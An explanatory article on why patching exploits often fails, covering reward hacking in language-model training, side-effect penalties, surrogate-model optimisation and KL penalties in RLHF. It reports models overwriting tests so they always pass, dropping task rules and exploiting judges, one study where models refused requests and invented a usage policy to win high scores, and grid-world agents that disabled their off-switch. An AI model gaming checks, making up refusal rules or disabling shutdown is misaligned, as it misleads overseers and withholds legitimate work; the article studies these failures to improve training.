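Any penalty above 0.05 makes square holes the best-scoring design. Raising it further changes nothing, because it doesn't apply to square holes. To get a solid plate, the manufacturer has to penalise round holes, square holes and slots. In general, the penalties have to cover every design that scores better than the intended one.

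Arbital's main example is a system that tries to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers start adding penalties.

| Plan that the programmers penalise | Next plan |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving people any prohibited drug | Developing a new drug that is not on the list |
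| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Using any machine to force heroin on people | Paying people to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it |
| Persuading people to use drugs | Going back to chores |

In the last step of the story, the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goal. It then finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

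The article expects the problem to recur under three conditions:

1. The system chooses plans by their results, or searches in some similar way, so a close relative of a blocked plan can serve the same goal.
2. The domain is so rich that people cannot be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of the blocked plan.
3. The system lacks an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

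Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. A programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check the whole board and see that no other square works in almost the same way. Chess is too complex for such a check, but it does not meet the third condition. A chess program can use an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep adding penalties for bad moves.

If the plate's thickness is the only variable, one limit rules out every plate that is too thin. If the optimiser can also cut holes, the manufacturer could add the full cost of failures to the objective. Weak plates would then be expensive whatever the shape of their holes, so the manufacturer would not need to list the forbidden designs.

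### Exploits that reappear after a patch

An early case comes from a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made such swaps slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ship to avoid losing agility.

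*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task for studying exploits in language models. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number, using each once. It returns its answer together with the code that tests it, and it earns the reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by changing the test or the problem. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others improved at the real task, so training can miss an exploit even when it is the easiest way to score.

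Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same task to test a penalty that covers only one exploit. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples that included some cheating. After reinforcement learning with no penalty, most of the model's answers replaced the test with one that always passes. A penalty for this exploit eliminated it, but in about 26% of its answers the model then removed the rule about using each number once. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

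A toy version with a much smaller model shows why the size of the penalty made no difference. The model earned 1 point for answering a simple question correctly and another 0.1 for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The penalty covered all of these words except "indeed". "A banana is yellow" scores 1 and "A banana is indeed yellow" scores 1.1, so the second answer is better however large the penalty on the other three words. The trained model consistently used "indeed". Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties have this effect and did not measure how common it is in practice.

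#### Patching simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, added a patch whenever a model found an exploit. They took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model then learned to write strategies that scored well in a simulation of each system. Nobody told it to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed.

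Liu and colleagues also multiplied all the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many of the historical loopholes the model found, as the plate example predicts. A social media strategy that never gets an account suspended loses nothing if the penalty for suspension rises from 100 points to 2,000.

In five of the settings, they continued for 100 rounds.

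| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Outputs that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Later strategies often kept the same basic exploit but followed the wording of the patches more closely. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that blocked the visible way of scoring but left the underlying mechanism in place. The patches had some effect, since the best scores mostly came early and almost nothing passed at the end. But rules that reject nearly everything may also reject legitimate strategies.

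The drug-patent rules show a similar sequence in real law. In 2003, Congress limited brand-name drug makers to one 30-month delay for each application to sell a generic version. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that their payments to keep generic competitors off the market could face antitrust scrutiny. Bills to stop them from moving patients to a slightly changed product had not become law by the time of the study. The model's early exploits led to patches in roughly the same order. The strategies were never tried on a real institution, and a language model both ran the simulation and judged which loopholes matched.

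#### When patching works

Patching works better when there is less to describe. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one language model look for exploits in automatic code checkers and another patch the checkers. They then tested the patched checkers against a stronger model.

| Set of tasks | Exploit attempts that succeeded, before | After |
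|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (one shared checker) | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench (77 varied tasks) | 39% | 17% |

On the varied tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, some versions of the patched checker rejected every honest solution until Zhong and colleagues had two overly broad patches relaxed. After that, 98% of honest solutions passed and the exploits still failed.

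A patch can also miss the exploit it is meant to block. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes seven exploitable coding tasks that a language model judged repaired. When the researchers ran the new tests, only one of the repairs had worked.

### Alternatives to a longer list of prohibitions

Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not do. A manufacturer could allow only solid rectangular plates at least 4 mm thick, which excludes holes of every shape, including shapes nobody has thought of. But this also excludes unanticipated good designs, such as a thinner plate with stiffening ribs.

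In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano accepts the basic argument but questions how much it matters. He thinks maximising a goal while penalising a few bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and he expects reasonable people to work on other designs. The penalties Ward and colleagues tested nevertheless have this form.

Another proposal is for the system to learn a general rule from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and its owner forbids each colour in turn. The robot could infer that it should not break any vase. This should work when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. It may fail when an unwanted rule is simpler. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be to get the button pressed.

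Ward and colleagues' remedy gives this idea some support. They add two sets of parameters to a model, let answers with a known exploit change only one set, and delete that set after training. In the arithmetic task, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers before the deletion and hardly cheated afterwards. It had never developed the other exploits, probably because the known one already earned the reward. In some of the toy tasks, it learned exploits that the check missed, and deleting the parameters suppressed those too. The method can still fail if what the model learns from known exploits does not carry over to unknown ones.

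#### Are constraints easier to add than people fear?

Some critics think that alignment theorists give up on constraints too soon. In a familiar argument, one person proposes a constraint, another finds a catastrophic way around it, and after a few rounds they conclude that constraints are hopeless. But each new way around may be much harder to carry out than the last. A constraint is enough if it makes the catastrophic plan harder, or less rewarding, than doing the job normally, even if catastrophe remains possible.

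A factory owner could ask for at most a million paperclips, rather than as many as possible, and require that they be made for under $10,000, within a year and without causing anyone's death. The cap removes any gain from taking over more resources, and the deadline rules out slow plans. The ban on deaths rules out many fast ones, since it would be very hard to overpower humanity without a single fatal accident.

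Whether this works depends on how quickly the workarounds get worse. In the plate example, each penalty raises the cost of the cheapest design with holes only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.25 and then to 1.30, but after three penalties none is left. If there were thousands of shapes costing between 1.20 and 2, the manufacturer would probably give up before penalising them all. Tight limits can also prevent useful work, because a system that ignores everything beyond the next minute cannot plan a long project. The critics' argument concerns catastrophes, so it does not rule out smaller harms.

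### Penalties on side effects in general

A designer who cannot list every kind of damage could instead penalise any large change to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a total reward of this form:

task reward − ρ × deviation

The deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison. In *relative reachability*, it is the average loss of access to other states:

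deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current state, s))

Here R(a, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state a to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s, smaller the longer it would take to get there, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it increases the deviation even if nobody has listed vases as valuable.

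Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The penalty weight ρ has to allow these changes while preventing needless damage. Suppose that walking through a vase saves a robot time worth 1 point, making an omelette is worth 50 points, and each action causes a deviation of 0.1.

| Weight ρ | Penalty for either action | Vase | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Broken | Made |
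| 100 | 10 | Intact | Made |
| 1,000 | 100 | Intact | Not made |

Any weight between 10 and 500 gives the right behaviour in both cases. A suitable weight exists only if the wanted changes earn more reward per unit of deviation than the unwanted ones.

#### From harm to inaction

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change its ability to pursue them. If Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent can expect for extra goal i after action a, the total reward is:

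task reward − ρ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

The extra goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because breaking or trapping something interferes with many goals at once.

In one of the grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck. The agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner when the weight ρ was too small, and it never went to the goal when ρ was above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its extra goals. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − ρ.

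Turner and colleagues mostly used a weight of 0.67, which leaves a reward of 0.33. They suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Mistakes along the way would tend to be failures to act, whereas raising the weight from zero until the damage stops risks harmful actions in the meantime.

Their method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In another grid world, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, because staying on did not reduce their abilities. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also prevent desirable changes.

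#### Bad behaviour that the penalty creates

Krakovna and colleagues found that a poorly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. The table shows two of their tests of relative reachability, in the version that accounts for travel time. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour.

| Baseline | Behaviour with the penalty | Score | Score with no penalty |
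|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | 0 | 0.8 |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Rescues a vase from the belt for a reward, then puts it back to break | 0 | 0.98 |

In the sushi test, the agent stops the customer from eating because the meal counts as an irreversible change from the starting state. In the vase test, an intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase would have broken without the agent.

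Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best, but these two penalties still scored 0. The agent lost no reward by interfering in either test, so even a tiny penalty could be enough to make it interfere.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solved both problems, but it can still fail when doing nothing is dangerous. For example, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. The penalty would therefore not count coffee spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

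Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight using a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a score outside a test would have little need for a general penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the system is in use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This avoids guessing the weight in advance, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

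## Designs optimised against a learned model

For every penalty so far, someone had to describe, at least roughly, what to avoid. That is much harder when the optimiser works with a *surrogate model*, a formula or neural network that predicts a design's quality from past tests. Engineers use surrogates because testing a new protein, material or robot can be slow and expensive. The optimiser should avoid the region where the surrogate is badly wrong, but nobody can find where that region begins without running the tests that the surrogate replaces.

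If no new tests are possible until the search is over, researchers call the problem *offline model-based optimisation*.

### Climbing a fitted model

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect past designs and their measured quality.
2. Fit a neural network that predicts quality, by minimising its average squared error on these records.
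3. Start from a design and change it in small steps that raise the predicted quality: new x = x + η × slope of the prediction.
4. Stop after a fixed number of steps and propose the final design.

The same procedure works downhill for a cost. Suppose the plate manufacturer does not know that the total cost is 0.5x + 18/x, and has only three records. Plates of 8, 9 and 10 mm cost 6.25, 6.50 and 6.80 in total. One smooth curve, a quadratic, fits all three exactly:

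predicted cost = 6.5 + 0.275(x − 9) + 0.025(x − 9)²

The table follows a search that starts from the 8 mm plate.

| Thickness (mm) | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 6.05 | 6.07 |
| 6 | 5.90 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 6.50 |

The predicted cost keeps falling until the 4 mm limit, but the true cost starts to rise at 6 mm. The final plate costs more than the starting plate. Kim and colleagues call this *objective hacking*.

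*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design wings, notes that its surrogate's errors are largest away from the data, where optimisation pushes designs. Picking the design with the best prediction also favours designs whose quality the surrogate overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse.

#### Why good average accuracy is not enough

A surrogate can be accurate for nearly all designs and still be useless for finding the best one. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this. One concerns a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Anyone who can evaluate these functions can minimise them easily, and a learner can predict them well on average from a modest number of records. Yet no algorithm that sees only such records can guarantee finding a point where the function's value is much less than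 0.5 above its minimum.

What matters is accuracy along the optimiser's own path. Suppose the true cost is convex and its slope is never steeper than G. If the surrogate's slope is wrong by at most ζ at every design the search visits, Qian and colleagues prove that the result exceeds the minimum by at most:

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

T is the number of steps and D is the greatest distance across the feasible region. The result is the average of the visited designs, and the step size has to suit G, D, ζ and T. More steps shrink the first term but leave ζD unchanged. But the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody can check it in advance.

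In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) searched for molecules that dissolve in oil rather than water, using a score that also rewards molecules with few rings. Only 2.7% of the recorded molecules had two or more rings. The surrogate's typical error was 4.6 across all the records but 25.5 for these molecules, more than twice the best recorded score of 11.3. A standard search then proposed a molecule with two rings.

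### Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of tests for these methods that became popular. The tasks include choosing the body shape of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the mix of elements in a superconductor. A score of 1 means that a design matches the best one in the full dataset, part of which the methods never see. Each method proposes 128 designs, and only the best one counts.

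On the Ant task, the best robot in the visible records scored 0.565. Plain gradient ascent started from the 128 best recorded robots and ended with a score of 0.293. But on the superconductor task, gradient ascent improved on the records, from 0.400 to 0.518, so optimising against a learned model does not always fail.

The superconductor scores should be treated with some caution because nobody made the proposed materials. The "true" values came from a second model, trained on more data. Its rankings agreed well with real measurements on materials held back from its training, but both models could be wrong about an unusual design. For Ant, the scores come from a physics simulation.

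### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, put the penalty into the surrogate's training. Their method, COMs, climbs the current surrogate for 50 steps from recorded designs, which produces designs whose quality it may overestimate. It then adjusts the surrogate to reduce this sum, and repeats both steps throughout training:

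½ × (average squared error on the records) + α × (average prediction for climbed designs − average prediction for recorded designs)

The term with weight α lowers the predictions for designs reached by climbing the surrogate. Subtracting the average prediction for recorded designs keeps the surrogate from lowering all its predictions together. After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays where training has corrected the surrogate.

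If α is too small, the surrogate still overestimates some bad designs. If it is too large, the surrogate rates every unfamiliar design below the recorded ones, and the search cannot move away from them. The right value depends on the scale of the objective, so rather than fix α, the COMs team set a limit τ on the gap between the two average predictions and adjusted α adaptively to enforce it. After they rescaled the objectives to a common range, τ = 0.5 worked for all their continuous tasks and τ = 2 for all their discrete ones.

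They also prove that, under several assumptions and with a large enough α, the surrogate does not on average overestimate the designs the optimiser finds. The designs may still be poor, because a surrogate that gave every unfamiliar design a very low score would also avoid overestimating them.

COMs averaged a normalised score of 0.985 across seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, and was the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task. In the Design-Bench tests, it scored 0.944 on Ant.

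### Charging for distance from the data

A designer can also keep the surrogate unchanged and penalise designs for how far they are from the recorded ones. For the plate, the penalty could be c for each millimetre below 8 mm, the thinnest plate on record. The search then stops at the thickness where thinning the plate by another millimetre would lower the predicted cost by exactly c.

| Charge c per mm | Final thickness (mm) | Predicted cost | True cost |
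|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 6.50 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 5.77 | 6.25 |
| 0.125 | 6.0 | 5.90 | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 6.14 | 6.15 |
| 0.225 or more | 8.0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

A charge of 0.125 gives the best plate, but the manufacturer cannot tell this from the three records. The predicted cost is lowest with no charge, so choosing the charge that minimises predicted cost would remove the protection.

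Distance is harder to define for a molecule or a protein. *PairIT* (2026), which trains a model to modify molecules, uses a standard measure of similarity to the starting molecule. With no similarity penalty, the model converged on molecules that the property predictor wrongly rated highly and that hardly resembled their starting points. A penalty weight of 5 restored the similarity and kept predicted activity high. Rejecting every molecule with a similarity below 0.2 worked about as well, with slightly lower activity.

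#### A critic that learns what the data look like

Yao and colleagues measure distance with a second neural network, a *critic*, which they train to give recorded designs higher scores than newly proposed ones. Their constraint requires a new design to score at least as high as the average recorded design. The search minimises:

−(predicted quality) + λ × (average critic score of the records − critic score of the design)

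The method recalculates the multiplier λ throughout the search. To test whether this mattered, Yao and colleagues also ran it with fixed weights. The table shows the true score of a single proposed design on three of their eight tasks, averaged over ten runs. Higher scores are better on all three tasks. Branin is a two-variable test function.

| Weight λ | Branin | Oil-soluble molecule | Protein brightness | Average rank, all eight tasks |
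|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.0 | −52.5 | 1.43 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | −9.8 | −4.4 | 1.43 | 3.9 |
| 1 | −7.9 | −83.9 | 1.43 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −5.2 | −43.3 | 1.66 | 2.4 |
| Critic only | −99.5 | −46.8 | 3.74 | 4.8 |
| Adaptive | −2.6 | 21.3 | 3.60 | 1.9 |

No fixed weight was best on every task. Using the critic alone gave the brightest protein but by far the worst result on Branin. The molecule scores varied so much between runs that the ranking of the fixed weights on that task means little.

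#### Charging for uncertainty

Distance from the data is only a rough guide to where a surrogate is wrong. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that an ordinary surrogate gives no warning when it overestimates a design. A surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty, σ(x), lets the search maximise a cautious score instead:

predicted quality − k × σ(x)

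The number k sets how cautious the search is. Kim and colleagues contrast this caution with searches that can run new tests, which often favour uncertain designs because testing them improves the model.

A simple way to allow for uncertainty is to train several surrogates and use the lowest prediction. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, this raised the score on Ant only from 0.273 to 0.282. The surrogates all learned from the same records, so they probably made similar mistakes.

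### Twenty-five methods compared

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The table shows the average of eight runs for some of these methods on three tasks. D'Kitty is another four-legged robot. GABO is the main version of Yao and colleagues' adaptive method.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | Mean rank of 25, all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | – |
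| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 12.0 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 10.3 |
| GABO | 0.038 | 0.719 | 0.374 | 21.1 |
| CMA-ES | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 12.2 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 3.1 |

COMs more than tripled the score of gradient ascent on Ant but did worse on the superconductor, where plain climbing already worked.

GABO ranked first in Yao and colleagues' tests but came close to last here. The two papers report nearly the same score for it on D'Kitty (0.72), so a faulty rerun does not seem to explain the difference. GABO did worst on Ant and the superconductor, two tasks that Yao and colleagues did not use. Although an adaptive multiplier can enforce the critic's limit, it cannot correct errors in what the critic measures.

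Qian and colleagues' method, UGTL, links recorded designs into paths along which quality tends to improve, trains a generative model on those paths and uses it to extend them. This focuses the learning on the kind of route a search would take, as they recommend based on their theory, but they do not prove that the method meets the theory's conditions.

These scores count only the best of 128 designs at the end of a search. *SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a method's designs should also stay better than the recorded ones throughout the search. Without new tests, the user cannot see when the true quality starts to fall, so a method whose designs peak early and then get worse is risky.

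### Searching only among valid designs

*OLEDLM* (2026), a language model that writes molecules for display screens as strings of text, sometimes produced strings that did not describe a molecule but still received good predictions from the surrogate. Without a penalty for invalid strings, 88.5% of its outputs were valid. Adding a penalty raised the share to 97.4% without making the predicted properties worse.

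The alternative is to search in a space that contains only valid designs. Bentley, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *COIL*, build such a space in three steps:

1. Generate several thousand designs that satisfy the constraint, ignoring the objective.
2. Train a network to convert each design into a new list of numbers, as long as the original list of variables, and then back into the design. Half of the network then turns new lists of numbers into designs like the examples.
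3. Search over the lists of numbers instead of the designs.

In one test, the search minimised the sum of the squares of up to ten variables, each of which had to exceed the one before it by between 8 and 10. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which looks for better designs by mixing and mutating old ones, struggled to meet these constraints and sometimes reached a good objective value only by violating them. When the same algorithm searched the learned space, it always met the constraints and also found good objective values.

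Bentley and colleagues advise against relying on the network for hard constraints, because it does not always learn the constraint and its quality varied between training runs. They also needed a way to produce 5,000 valid examples without much computation.

A surrogate can give a valid design too high a score. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, therefore treat the risk that a design breaks a stated constraint separately from the risk that it satisfies every constraint but lies far from the data. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes the second kind of failure in drug design. Docking scores estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, and a generator can inflate them by adding long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places. The resulting molecules are real but often make poor drugs.

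*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) reports a similar exploit in materials. The reward depended on how a crystal's energy compared with that of known competitors, and the generator learned to produce single-element crystals, which scored well without being better materials. The researchers first withheld the reward for crystals with few known competitors. They then closed the exploit by penalising every single-element crystal, including any good ones.

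### What a charge on distance gives up

A really new design is also far from the data. Design-Bench describes this conflict as one of the field's central challenges, since beating the best recorded design usually means moving away from the data.

A model can be right about a design unlike any in its training data. Suppose quality is −x² − y², and the best records are (0, 3) and (3, 0), each with a quality of −9. The first has the ideal x and the second has the ideal y, so a model that learns the two effects separately can predict that (0, 0) is better than both. Suppose the search also incurs a penalty of c for each unit of distance from the nearest record. Starting from (0, 3), it stops at y = c/2, so a penalty of 2 leaves it at (0, 1) and a penalty of 6 keeps it at the record. Because the model is perfectly accurate here, the penalty only makes the result worse.

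The benchmarks show signs of the same loss. The highest average on Ant, 1.712, came from CMA-ES, which has no protection against surrogate errors. It repeatedly samples designs and shifts its sampling towards those with the best predicted scores. Its results varied widely between runs, and it did worse than the records on D'Kitty, so its success on Ant was partly luck.

How much protection is useful depends on how many designs the user can test at the end. The table shows the average true score in Yao and colleagues' molecule task with and without the adaptive penalty.

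| Designs tested | No charge | Adaptive charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −52.5 | 21.3 |
| Best of 128 | 135.3 | 122.1 |

When only one molecule was tested, the search without a penalty did far worse than the best recorded molecule, which scored 11.3. When 128 were tested, it did at least as well as the search with the penalty, and its best molecules scored about twelve times as high as any on record. A laboratory that can discard 127 failures can therefore use a much smaller penalty than a doctor choosing one dose for a patient.

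According to *WingBench*, an untested design is worth delivering, on average, only if its chance of working multiplied by its expected score exceeds the score of the best tested design. If the best tested wing scores 20, an untested one that should score 30 needs more than a two-in-three chance of working. The benchmark's baseline methods never deliver an untested design once they have a working one.

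New tests reduce the need for a penalty. Suppose the manufacturer makes the 4 mm plate that the surrogate recommended and finds it costs 6.50, not the predicted 5.75. If the surrogate is then a cubic curve through all four records, the next search starts at 8 mm and ends at 6.24 mm, where the true cost is within 0.01 of the minimum.

*Learning While Searching* (2026) reports that, for designs with many variables, correcting a surrogate at one proposed design at a time fixes its prediction there but not its slope, so the search stalls. After the surrogate was retrained on stored results, following its slope improved the design in 92% of checks on one simulated task and 79% on another.

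## Penalties for drifting from a reference model in language-model training

Chatbot developers also optimise against a surrogate. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot rate every answer a model produces during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

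Training a language model too hard against a reward model leads to over-optimisation, as with any surrogate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overused phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of this. The usual protection is a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from a *reference model*, normally a copy of the model from before this training began.

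### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives the answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is:

KL = sum over all answers of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. A model that always gives an answer the reference gives one time in a thousand has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9. (The logarithms are natural, so the unit is called a nat.) Training maximises:

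average score − ρ × KL

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the model usually receives a score only when the answer is complete, while the program spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. The penalty for each token is ρ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the model being trained and the reference model.

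The best policy has a simple formula. Moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged, so score(y) − ρ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(score(y)/ρ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula reweights the reference model's answers, so an extra ρ points of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

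Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reward model gives an ordinary answer 1 and a good one 2, and both deserve their scores. The third answer is confident nonsense that deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The reference model produces the ordinary answer 79.9% of the time, the good one 20% and the nonsense 0.1%.

| Weight ρ | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | KL | Average score | Average true quality |
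|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 70.5% | 29.1% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 58.6% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 0.13 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 39.8% | 52.8% | 7.4% | 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 29.8% | 55.1% | 15.1% | 1.02 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 6.28 | 3.86 | 0.13 |

True quality peaks at a penalty weight ρ of about 0.6, but the average score keeps rising as the weight falls further, so the score alone can't be used to detect the decline in quality. The overrated answer starts out 200 times rarer than the good one. Its two extra points multiply its relative probability by exp(2/ρ), which exceeds 200 once ρ is below about 0.38, making the overrated answer more common than the good one. The penalty depends only on how rare an answer is under the reference model, so it offers much less protection if the reward model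 overrates a common answer.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies.

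They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

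Each method has its own values of α, which sets the early gain, and β, which sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

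Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train a proxy, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

#### The KL penalty and early stopping

Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

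They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its previous version, so drift was somewhat restricted even in the runs without a KL penalty.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with a much larger model as the gold standard. They ran the training without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. In all five settings, the model learned to exploit the judge in much the same way.

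In one experiment, models trained against judges that reason before giving a score learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. This fooled the gold judge into giving very high scores, so a rising gold score does not always mean better answers.

Some newer training methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

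#### How much drift the data can support

A developer who uses a KL penalty still has to decide how much drift to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect this to the amount of human feedback. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of σ, and a share p of them are relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most:

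σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more drift does not raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, this threshold is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much feedback raises the ceiling by only 37%.

To test whether the best gold score grows with data as predicted, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, but log M explained 99.0%, so this result does not distinguish between the two. Growth proportional to M explained only 57%. They applied best-of-n sampling and the reweighting formula to sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

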